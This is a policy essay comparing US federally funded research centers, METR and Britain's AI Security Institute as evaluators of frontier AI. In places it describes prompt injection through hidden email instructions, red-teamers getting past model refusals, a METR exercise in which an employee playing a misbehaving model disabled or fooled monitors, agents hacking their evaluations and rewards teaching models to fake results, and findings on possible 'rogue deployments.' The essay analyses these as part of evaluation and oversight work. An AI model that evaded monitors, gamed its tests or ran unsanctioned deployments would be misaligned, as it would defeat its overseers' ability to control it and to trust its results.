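The Federation of American Scientists' list of public JASON studies, which ends in January 2022, includes no other report on AI. JASON may have written about language models since then, possibly in secret. Its recent publications are on more familiar subjects. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), dated March 25, assesses research on how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons will last, as Congress requested.

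JASON answers the questions that agencies send it, so its silence may reflect its sponsors' choices more than its members'. The Pentagon did get advice on generative AI from one of its own advisory committees, the Defense Science Board. Only people with a government access card can read the board's final briefing, dated February 2025.

### RAND's work on biological weapons and stolen models

RAND, unlike JASON, has tested language models itself. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) examined whether the models available in summer 2023 would help a terrorist group plan an attack. The experiment covered only planning, not laboratory work.

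The researchers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Teams of three, which RAND called cells, played the attackers. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models. RAND added three more cells with different skills, all with a language model, for a total of 15.

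Eight judges, four of them experts in biology and four in security, gave each plan one score for its biology and another for its operation, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). RAND combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operation would get √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower figure makes more sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

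The cells with language models did not do significantly better than the others. They scored 0.22 points lower on average, according to AI CERTs, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. RAND concluded that language models at the time could not help plan a biological attack. The problematic answers the models gave mostly repeated what was already on the internet.

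That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Only four teams worked without a model, so differences between teams could easily have hidden a modest effect of model access. RAND itself thought that the teams' skills and approach probably mattered far more than access to a model. It also said that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that some cells also struggled to get past the models' safety features, so RAND added a cell of people experienced with language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding cells. A single cell is weak evidence, and its members were also good at reading the research literature on those models. But because RAND left the models' refusals in place, the experiment may have measured the safeguards, and the users' skill at evading them, as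 much as the models' knowledge.

RAND's experiment used no classified information and required no security clearances, so a university could have run it. RAND did the research outside its four FFRDCs, in a division that philanthropic gifts help to fund.

#### A different conclusion a year later

Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey, reached a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argued that models could already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. They also argued that earlier safety assessments had underestimated the danger, partly because the assessors assumed that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up at a laboratory bench and can't easily write down. They gave examples of people without formal training who had carried out difficult technical work, and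 identified steps that a model could explain in words.

The disagreement is about whether good instructions are enough for a beginner to succeed. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers but did not watch anyone follow them. Many biologists would reply that experiments fail for reasons that aren't in any protocol, and that a beginner with perfect instructions may still fail. Brent and McKelvey's examples show that some amateurs succeed, but not how many tried and failed.

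The two RAND studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest. The earlier one compared teams of people using models from 2023. The later one examined what newer models could explain, with no comparison group. Because the models had improved and the method had also changed, nobody can tell how much of the change in RAND's view came from each. Repeating the first experiment with newer models and more teams would have been the best way to find out.

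RAND has since worked on narrower tests. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade models' instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that a model could provide relevant steps, but said they needed to check the grading software more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions. Automated grading is useful because developers release models faster than expert judges can read their answers.

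*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating specialized biology software. The agents managed the first steps, which could let people with less expertise use such software. The researchers recommended testing whether agents can use it to design something dangerous, which is a much harder task.

#### Protecting the weights

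RAND's most influential work on AI may be its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They asked what it would take to stop someone from stealing a frontier model. They used published evidence and interviews with about 30 specialists, some of them at AI companies, to list 38 ways to attack, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. They then defined five security levels according to the attacker a company could withstand. Level 1 should stop an amateur, level 3 an organized criminal group or a determined insider, and level 5 the best-equipped governments when the theft is their top priority. They thought protection against the strongest attackers would need far more investment over several years.

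Google DeepMind, which sells AI, later adopted an outside adviser's standard by using RAND's levels to set security targets in its own safety framework. Developers want to protect their model weights, and a shared scale lets them state a goal without describing their defenses. But the public can't tell from the scale whether a company has reached the level it claims. That would require an inspection, which RAND has no right to conduct.

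### MITRE's catalog and test facilities

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of how attackers target systems that contain AI, similar to its CVE catalog of software flaws. It published the first version in 2020 with Microsoft and other companies. Each entry describes a technique and the goal it serves, and the catalog also includes defenses and accounts of real or demonstrated attacks. In one technique, called prompt injection, an attacker could email a company hidden instructions that tell the chatbot reading its mail to forward private records. A security team can look up the technique, see how attackers have used it and try it on its own chatbot.

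*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that began in 2024 and added more than 45 techniques and variations, 10 defenses and 20 case studies to the ATLAS catalog, many of them about AI agents. MITRE now updates the catalog every month and has started issuing quick reports on major incidents, which is one response to the concern that AI changes faster than advisers can write about it.

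Sixteen companies contributed to the ATLAS catalog, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Verizon, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most of the contributors defend or use AI systems, so the catalog reflects what customers see. Its size is little evidence of how many attacks it has prevented. ATLAS mostly doesn't cover the harm a model could do to other people, such as by helping to attack a power grid.

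In 2024, MITRE opened a laboratory in McLean, Virginia, where staff look for weaknesses in AI systems that agencies plan to use, for example by simulating attacks. It also built the Federal AI Sandbox, an Nvidia supercomputer that lets agencies develop and test AI models without buying their own machines.

In *OCCULT* (2025), Michael Kouremetis and other MITRE researchers tested how well language models could help hackers. They reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, correctly answered over 90% of their hardest multiple-choice questions on offensive hacking. They also tested models from Meta and the French company Mistral as attackers in a simulated network, where newer versions did clearly better than older ones. MITRE could test all these models without asking permission because their developers had published the weights. This is as close to independent testing as any of these bodies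 has come in public, and it works only for models with published weights.

In December 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose MITRE to run two new AI centers, one for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from hackers. NIST is putting in $20 million (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity*). NIST said the centers would develop the evaluations and advances needed to protect American dominance in AI, counter adversaries' use of it and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. The head of NIST said the aim was to "remove barriers to American AI innovation" (MITRE 2025).

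The infrastructure center could produce useful tests, but neither center is responsible for judging whether a frontier model is safe to release. NIST wants to increase the use of AI, and an evaluator that shares that goal may have some trouble telling its sponsor to wait. MITRE (2024) wrote that it works with "no political or commercial pressures" because it sells no products and has no shareholders, but this claim is much easier to accept for commercial pressure than for political pressure.

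Much of MITRE's other work is building AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence, Real Innovation* (2025) describes work on AI for autonomous military and civilian missions, and on speeding up agencies' paperwork. MITRE also advises on policy. In May 2025 it answered a White House request for ideas on the national AI research plan and allowed the government to reuse its text without attribution (MITRE 2025). This is convenient for officials, but readers of the eventual plan might not know which parts came from MITRE.

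### Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute

Lincoln Laboratory mostly builds AI for the military and develops ways to test it. Since 2019 its staff have worked with MIT professors and Air Force personnel in an Air Force-funded AI program, on problems such as weather prediction and scheduling cargo plane crews. For the Pentagon's AI office, Lincoln wrote software that lets testers connect different image-recognition models, data sets and measurements without rewriting their code each time. A tester could use it to check whether a model that spots tanks still works in fog.

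This would have helped with the targeting system that failed when the enemy changed its camouflage. Testing a general-purpose language model is a different problem because the model has no fixed task and no list of right answers. Lincoln has the equipment to study such models on a modest scale. In October 2025 MIT announced that the laboratory's new machine, TX-GAIN, had more than 600 Nvidia processors and was the most powerful AI supercomputer at any American university. Lincoln's researchers use it for biological defense, cybersecurity and other government work.

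The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department. It has had a team for computer security emergencies since 1988, when a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. In 2023 it set up a similar team for AI systems, which collects reports of security flaws, studies them and helps the people affected fix them. The institute also teaches what it calls AI engineering, the methods for building AI systems that work reliably outside a laboratory. JASON recommended something close to this in 2017, though the institute might well have done it anyway.

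In 2024 SEI researchers and OpenAI staff wrote a paper on testing what language models can do in cybersecurity. They argued that evaluators should use realistic tasks as well as tests of factual knowledge, because a model might know the name of every attack and still be unable to carry one out. The advice was good, and OpenAI's experience must have improved it. But OpenAI sells language models, and it was helping to decide how people should test them. If a government contract were at stake, this would look like the conflict of interest that procurement lawyers call "biased ground rules."

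### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories have by far the most computing power of any FFRDCs. In November 2025 their machines at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne held the top three places on the main public ranking of supercomputers, though AI companies seldom enter their own machines. Laboratory scientists mostly use the machines to simulate such things as weapons, weather and materials, but they increasingly use them for AI.

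The closest ties between these bodies and frontier developers date from 2025. That January, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at Livermore and Sandia. This would put a copy of the model's weights in a government laboratory, and the Commerce Department's testing office is not known to have one. But the model was meant to help with research and nuclear security, and OpenAI did not announce any right for the laboratories to publish what they learned about its dangers.

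A month later the department gathered about a thousand scientists at nine laboratories to try models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. At a smaller workshop at Oak Ridge in May 2025, 14 teams tried language models on fusion and fission research. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) reports that the teams found the models good at summarizing the literature and planning early work, but weaker at advanced simulation code and designing new materials. Scientists can learn in one day whether a tool is useful, but they need longer to find out when it will mislead an expert.

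These arrangements have grown into a national program. President Trump established the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data with AI and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In February 2026 it published 26 scientific challenges for the program, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

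The laboratories have also tested models for dangerous knowledge, and they have secret information that companies cannot easily get. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear weapon cannot fully check the model's answers, because the facts needed to judge them are secret. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories and has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. By Anthropic's own account, the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The government's experts could describe dangerous questions without revealing the secrets behind them.

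Los Alamos made a similar start in biology in 2024, when it and OpenAI announced a plan to test whether a model that can see and hear would help people carry out standard laboratory tasks. Neither of RAND's studies of biological weapons could answer that question, because answering it requires watching people work.

### Which of them could test a frontier model

The table covers public work, and the Energy Department's laboratories in particular may have done much more in secret.

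| Body | Main work on AI | Public tests of language models | How it got the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Two advisory reports in 2017 | None | Not applicable |
| RAND | Policy, biological risk, security of weights | Yes, on biology | Ordinary use, in the 2024 experiment |
| MITRE | Attacks on AI, tools for agencies | Yes, on hacking | Published weights, in *OCCULT* |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Military AI and ways to test it | Mainly tools for testing image recognition | Not applicable |
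| Software Engineering Institute | Secure and reliable AI systems | Mainly advice on how to test | Wrote the advice with OpenAI |
| Energy Department laboratories | Scientific research, nuclear risk | Some, with many results secret | Agreements with developers |

None of these bodies has publicly shown that it can choose its own tests for an unreleased frontier model and report the results whether or not the developer likes them. RAND comes closest to choosing its own questions, and it published an alarming conclusion a year after a reassuring one. It has this freedom partly because donors, rather than a sponsoring agency, fund much of its AI work. MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute have the skills to test whether a model can break into computers, but they would need the developer's permission to study a model whose weights are private.

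The Energy Department's laboratories are the obvious choice for testing AI models on nuclear weapons, and they are probably strong candidates for biology too. They have cleared scientists, secure buildings and the computers to run a large model without the developer watching. If the government wanted an FFRDC to test a frontier model next month, it would probably have to start with one of them.

But the laboratories are also the developers' customers. Their scientists use the companies' models every day, and the department that sponsors them has promised to double research productivity with the companies' help. A laboratory that found a serious danger in one of those models would be reporting a problem with the department's flagship program. It could easily report a nuclear danger, because the department has always taken that risk seriously and the developer wants to know about it. It would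 be harder to report that a model its own scientists relied on tended to deceive users, or was too unreliable for the department's planned work.

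## Could such a body keep up with frontier AI?

An Energy Department laboratory could probably start testing a frontier model next month. It is less clear that any FFRDC could still give good advice on the models of two years from now. To do so, a center would have to hire people who understand the newest systems, keep them current even though they don't build such systems themselves, pay for the computing, and give its advice in time to be useful. A center that failed at any of these would still be free of commercial interests, but its advice would be out of date.

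### Hiring the people

The first obstacle is pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which proposes an AI center for the Commerce Department, reports that new PhDs at AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that covers most federal employees, and senior researchers five times or more. The cap is a little under $200,000 a year, so a new PhD who chose a government job would often give up about $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher about $800,000 or more.

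An FFRDC's operator does not have to follow the federal pay scale, but the government limits how much it will reimburse most contractors for each employee's pay. The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 set that cap at $487,000 a year. The cap rises with private-sector wages and has since passed $600,000, and an agency can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills it needs. Within the cap, a center could match a company's offer to a new PhD, but it would need an exception or money from elsewhere to match a $1 million offer to a senior researcher. Even where the law allows a high salary, a sponsor may balk at paying a contractor's staff three times what its own officials earn.

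The Federation argues that some people will accept lower pay. Many senior researchers in industry must work on their employer's agenda and have few chances to do basic research they can publish, and many of the best have been looking for university posts at much lower salaries. A center could offer them important problems, the right to publish and a public purpose. The Federation gives no figures for how many would come. The sponsor also usually controls what a center publishes, so a center that wanted to recruit on the right to publish would first have to get it written into the sponsoring agreement.

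Security clearances shrink the pool further because they normally require US citizenship, and many leading AI researchers working in the United States are not citizens. But the Federation thinks that much of the work needs no classified information, so a center could clear some of its staff and hire the rest from anywhere.

### Staying current without building

Lincoln Laboratory's engineers learn largely by building working prototypes. They find out which parts fail and can then tell the Air Force which of a contractor's promises are plausible. An AI center could not do this at full scale because it could not afford to train a frontier model. Its staff would miss things that people learn by training models, such as how easily test questions slip into the training data, or how rewarding a model for finishing a task can teach it to fake the result.

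METR ran into this limit in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Part of the assessment concerned whether a company could catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning records. That works only if the model has to write down its reasoning to solve hard problems, which depends partly on the design of the network. METR tested how well the models performed without written reasoning, but it also drew on the companies' information about their designs and their statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. It concluded that monitoring was likely to work. Without the design information, an evaluator could not have concluded this with much confidence, and METR had to take the companies' word for some of the evidence.

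A center can run cheaper experiments, such as the Federation's suggestion of training small models from scratch. This would teach staff much of the craft, though some behavior appears only in large models. A center can also learn by attacking AI companies' safeguards. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, to test the software that watches for one. The employee disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought that current models would find the same attack very hard. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research did a similar exercise at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities.

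An engineer learns much the same lesson from attacking a system as from building a prototype, because both involve handling a real system and finding out how it breaks. An attack takes a few weeks of someone's time instead of a training run, but the company has to give the engineer access.

### Paying for the computing

Testing a model is far cheaper than making one. The Federation estimates that a center would need millions of dollars a year in computing to run experiments on existing models, while creating a single industry-scale model would cost tens or hundreds of millions. The largest models of 2026 may well cost more. The smaller of the Federation's two designs for a center would cost a few tens of millions a year, so a $5 million computing bill would leave most of the budget for staff.

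Testing costs more as models improve, however. Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far models could get in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It averaged ten runs of each of the newest models, allowing up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per run. The models kept making progress as the token limit rose, so a test that stops early understates what a patient attacker could do. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten full-length runs cost $10,000, which any FFRDC could afford. A hundred such tests on each of a dozen models would cost $12 million.

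People may cost an evaluator as much as chips. To say that a task takes 20 hours, an evaluator has to find skilled people and time them. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks takes 3,000 hours, or $450,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If each task takes two working weeks, the total rises to 12,000 hours and $1.8 million. An FFRDC could pay that, but finding enough experts willing to spend two weeks on a test problem might take months.

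An FFRDC could use its federal budget to buy tokens, which would be an advantage over METR. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens from the companies whose models it evaluates.

### Answering in time

Evaluators track progress partly by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In an April letter to British businesses, reported by Tom Quinn, ministers gave a figure of four months, citing the institute's testing.

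Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/*d*) in that time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 3.8 | 14 times |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 22.6 times |

At the fastest rate, if the best model could complete a one-hour task on the day an agency announced its new center, the best model on opening day could complete a 22-hour task, or nearly three working days of work.

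The measure has several weaknesses. The institute calls its set of hacking tasks narrow, and it could not tell whether the two newest models marked a faster trend or a one-time jump. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the trend counts a task as within reach at 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute allowed 40 times as many tokens in its longest network attacks. METR also found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger, so the last row of the table does not show a 22-fold increase in risk. In METR's tests, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

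But even at the pace in the slowest row, a new center that spent its start-up period writing a fixed set of tests could open with tests that every new model passes. Missiles overtook SAGE in much the same way. The center's trained staff, secure rooms and agreements with developers would keep their value, since they do not go out of date every four months.

An agency could skip most of the wait by using a center that already exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and a center of the Institute for Defense Analyses as possible assessors of frontier models, because they already have defense contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. They would still have to hire or retrain people, since few of the centers have published tests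 of language models.

Once it is open, a center also has to finish each job quickly. An executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before the models go to selected outside partners. RAND's experiment on biological attacks gave each team seven weeks, which would not have fit in that period. Waiting for the sponsor to approve the task could also use up some of the 30 days. A standing order to test every new model as it arrives would avoid that wait. It would not require a change in the rules, because sponsors already give their centers work that lasts for years.

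### Two bodies that already test frontier models

METR and Britain's AI Security Institute don't sell AI, and both regularly evaluate frontier models. They have had to solve the same problems and have used quite different methods.

#### The AI Security Institute

The British government created the institute in November 2023, inside what is now its science and technology department. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing (AI Security Institute's *About*). At 2026 exchange rates, £66 million is about $88 million, more than any of RAND's four centers spent in fiscal 2024. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's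 AI testing office, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

The institute pays little by industry standards. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star. That is about $195,000, almost exactly the American federal pay cap. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion.

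The institute also offers things that a company cannot. On its *Careers* page, it promises freedom to pursue research without product pressure, chances to publish, and direct influence on how governments handle frontier AI. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and not every job requires security vetting. Keeping people may be harder than attracting them. By November 2026, the *Careers* page listed Geoffrey Irving, who has led teams at leading AI companies, as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as the former research director. Two departures are weak evidence, especially at a place where people come for a tour of duty, but a permanent adviser would need to keep replacing such people.

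The results are good evidence that a small body can produce useful findings. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely.

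Its advice also reaches the prime minister quickly. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that on November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. The letter said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that AI capabilities could, with high uncertainty, outrun people's ability to control them. An adviser inside the government can reach the head of government much more easily than one that has to go through a contract office.

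In at least one area, the institute's tests are no longer hard enough for the most capable model tested. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. The tests can show only the minimum ability of a model that completes them, so the institute has to build harder networks to learn more. It is also unclear how much the institute knows about how the models are made. The Star reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models, but the institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches." Both could be true if companies describe their general methods but withhold the details.

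#### METR

METR is much smaller. Its website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff. A job advertisement still online in April 2025 gave a total of about 20 (METR's *Senior Software Engineer*). Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a third-party charity profile, gives an operating budget of $8.2 million in 2025. If that is roughly right, METR spent about a third as much as MITRE's smallest center did in fiscal 2024. It will grow, since donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

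METR has raised its pay to attract researchers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that AI companies' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained them, so METR has to compete directly for people who might otherwise work at those companies. In April 2025 it advertised research jobs at $158,000 to $276,000. By March 2026 the range was $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional researchers, and in August it offered $286,000 to $503,000 for running evaluations. These are different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but the top of the range for research rose by about 60% in a year. METR calls its base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, though it cannot offer employees shares that might make them rich.

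In 2025 METR published a trend in time horizons that made AI progress look very fast, but also an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Its 2026 assessment of four companies' internal models concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The assessment covered February and March and came out in May. By the four-month rule, the best models could by then do tasks about 50% longer.

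In its August advertisement, METR also described its own time horizon test as "close to saturation" and expected the replacement to be running on models over the next 6 to 18 months. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of between 3 and 22 in that period. So an established, well-regarded evaluator may need about as long to replace one test as the government needs to set up an FFRDC. METR also admits that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require.

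Security is another weak point. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What their success says about FFRDCs

The two bodies show that people will work on frontier AI for an employer that doesn't sell it, and that such an employer can find serious flaws in a new model within days. They are weaker evidence that an FFRDC could do the same, because neither is an FFRDC and some of their advantages come from not being one.

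Britain's institute is part of a government department. The Federation argues for an FFRDC mainly because federal hiring rules make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit, but Britain dealt with similar rules by adding a special allowance to its technical staff's pay and setting up a team inside the civil service. The United States could in principle do the same for its own testing office, whose $10 million budget probably holds it back at least as much as its legal form does. But American salaries are higher than British ones, so a pay ceiling near $195,000 might attract fewer people in San Francisco than in London.

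METR has no sponsor, so it can choose its own questions and publish awkward findings without an agency's approval. A sponsor that wanted an FFRDC to work like METR would have to give up much of the control that the Defense Department normally keeps.

The institute also helps fund METR and works with it, and both recruit from the same small group of people, as would a new FFRDC. If the FFRDC hired 30 evaluators away from METR, it would give the government an adviser but add little to what is known about AI.

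An FFRDC might do better at the things the other two find hard. It has guarded buildings and staff experienced in handling secrets, and METR's security incidents suggest that both are worth having. Its funding lasts for years at a time. An engineering center like MITRE's is also meant to provide the scale and reliability that METR lacks. It might be sensible for small groups like METR to invent new tests and for an FFRDC to run them repeatedly on every model.

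### Does the expertise have to stay in the companies?

Some people doubt that any outside body can keep up, however well it hires. They argue that real understanding of frontier AI comes from training the largest models. Company researchers run experiments that nobody else can afford, see which data and rewards produce which behavior, and learn of new abilities months before the public does. A researcher who leaves a company for a government center brings this knowledge, but it soon goes out of date. These skeptics conclude that outside advisers always work with old information, and that a government would do better to make companies legally responsible for their own judgments.

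Judging an AI system takes different skills from building one. An official who reviews a drug trial need not have discovered the drug, but does need to know how trials go wrong and what a company would be tempted to leave out. Similarly, an AI evaluator needs to design a test that the model cannot cheat on and to think like someone who wants to misuse the model. AI companies have their own safety teams with inside knowledge, yet the AI Security Institute still found major gaps in all the leading models, and academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of one. A METR employee found holes in the companies' monitoring systems in three weeks.

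These examples are strong evidence that outsiders can find faults, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a system is safe. Judging safety is harder because a tester who finds no fault may have missed one. The drug reviewer also has an advantage that AI evaluators lack, since a company must hand over its trial data before it can sell the drug.

Whether such a body could keep up depends on what the government wants to know. An adviser who has never trained a large model can find out whether this month's version could help someone shut down a power grid, given the model and enough tokens. To judge whether the next version might hide that ability during a test, the adviser would need to know how the company trained it, including what the training rewarded. That knowledge starts inside the company, but former employees can bring some of it with them, and a company can disclose the rest,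 as the four companies in METR's assessment partly did. Without either source, an adviser could only test each finished model and guess about the next one.

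## Proposals for a new AI advisory body

An outside adviser could learn much of what it needs to know about frontier AI from former company researchers and company disclosures, but someone has to employ the researchers and persuade the companies to disclose. The government could do this through a new FFRDC, a larger office of its own, a panel of part-time scientists like JASON, or the FFRDCs that already work for the Pentagon. The main alternative is for AI companies to hire private auditors.

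A good adviser would have no stake in the companies it assesses and could give its sponsor bad news without losing its position. It would also have access to unreleased models and company records, have experts who understand them, and work fast enough to report before officials have to decide. The Federation of American Scientists, which publishes memos by many writers who do not always agree, has published detailed plans for three of the four designs.

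### A new FFRDC at the Commerce Department

The Federation calls its proposed center the National AI Laboratory. Its staff would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, turn those methods into technical standards, and look for security weaknesses in American and foreign models. They would also help the Commerce Department decide which models and chips need export controls, and help it promote American AI abroad. They would do both long-term research, partly because it attracts good scientists, and quick assessments of new models.

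The plan has a pilot and a full-scale version. The pilot, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is about the scale of the one FFRDC the department already sponsors, the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs. The pilot could not do everything on the list, but it would show sooner whether the idea works. As an example of the full scale, the Federation cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff. Its budget is about $130 million a year, 13 times that of CAISSI, the department's own AI testing office.

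#### The legal steps

To create the center, Commerce would have to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose requirements the Federation and Gallo describe.

1. Commerce shows that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need.
2. It shows that it has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work objectively.
3. It defines the center's mission, sets up controls on costs and plans for reasonably steady funding.
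4. It publishes at least three notices over 90 days, on the government's contracting website and in the Federal Register, describing the center and asking for comments.
5. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, in the White House, reviews the plan.
6. Commerce chooses an operator that is free of organizational conflicts of interest and signs an agreement of at most five years.

The agency head then notifies the National Science Foundation, which adds the center to its master list but has no say in whether it qualifies.

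Supporters of a new center may find it hard to show an unmet need. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Software Engineering Institute serves the Pentagon, that MITRE's cybersecurity center doesn't do general model evaluation, and that the Energy Department's laboratories mainly use AI for science. But in October 2026 it also published a memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, who argues that four existing Pentagon centers could assess frontier models. The two positions are compatible, because Liu wants models' hacking ability tested for security agencies, while Commerce also needs standards and export advice. A trade association opposed to a new center could still cite Liu's memo in its comments.

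Commerce could have even more trouble showing that it can judge the work. The Federation says CAISSI would do this, but by November 2026 CAISSI had a budget of $10 million and no permanent head. If the department lets CAISSI decline, it will have nobody qualified to judge a center costing $130 million. A new FFRDC would therefore supplement a competent in-house office rather than replace it, and the Federation also wants CAISSI to grow.

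#### How long it takes

The cybersecurity center is a useful guide because Commerce created it under the same rules. The department published the first notice on April 22, 2013, and awarded MITRE the contract 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. The middle column shows those dates, and the right-hand column applies the same intervals to an AI center whose first notice appears on January 4, 2027.

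| Step | Cybersecurity center | AI center at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | April 22, 2013 | January 4, 2027 |
| Earliest end of the 90 days | July 21, 2013 | April 4, 2027 |
| Contract with the operator | September 24, 2014 | June 7, 2028 |

The required notices account for only 90 of the 520 days. Choosing an operator and negotiating terms probably took up much of the rest, so an agency in a hurry might save a few months on those steps. The operator would still have to hire people and reach agreements with developers.

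An act of Congress does not necessarily make it quicker to set up an FFRDC. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 authorized the Department of Homeland Security to establish FFRDCs, and its first one opened in April 2004. The department began replacing that center in April 2008 and selected MITRE as the new operator in 2009.

#### Why the Pentagon cannot do it

The Defense Department has more experience with FFRDCs than Commerce, but it cannot create another because of a ban that Congress has renewed every year since 1993. Gallo cites section 8026 of Public Law 119-75 as a recent version. Congress could drop the ban in any year's bill or add an exception for AI. The ban covers only the Defense Department, so Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security could still sponsor an AI center.

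The Pentagon could instead set up a university-affiliated research center (UARC) after reviewing its needs and holding a competition among universities. A UARC has more freedom than a federally funded research center to compete for private contracts, so an AI developer might hesitate to show it an unreleased model.

#### How the laboratory would do

The FFRDC rules would keep the National AI Laboratory from selling products, but its independence would also depend on its operator. The Federation suggests that a nonprofit devoted to measuring AI could run it. Such a group might have donors who invest in AI companies, as RAND did, or get free computing from the developers it tests, as METR does. The Commerce Department would have to check for both conflicts before signing an agreement.

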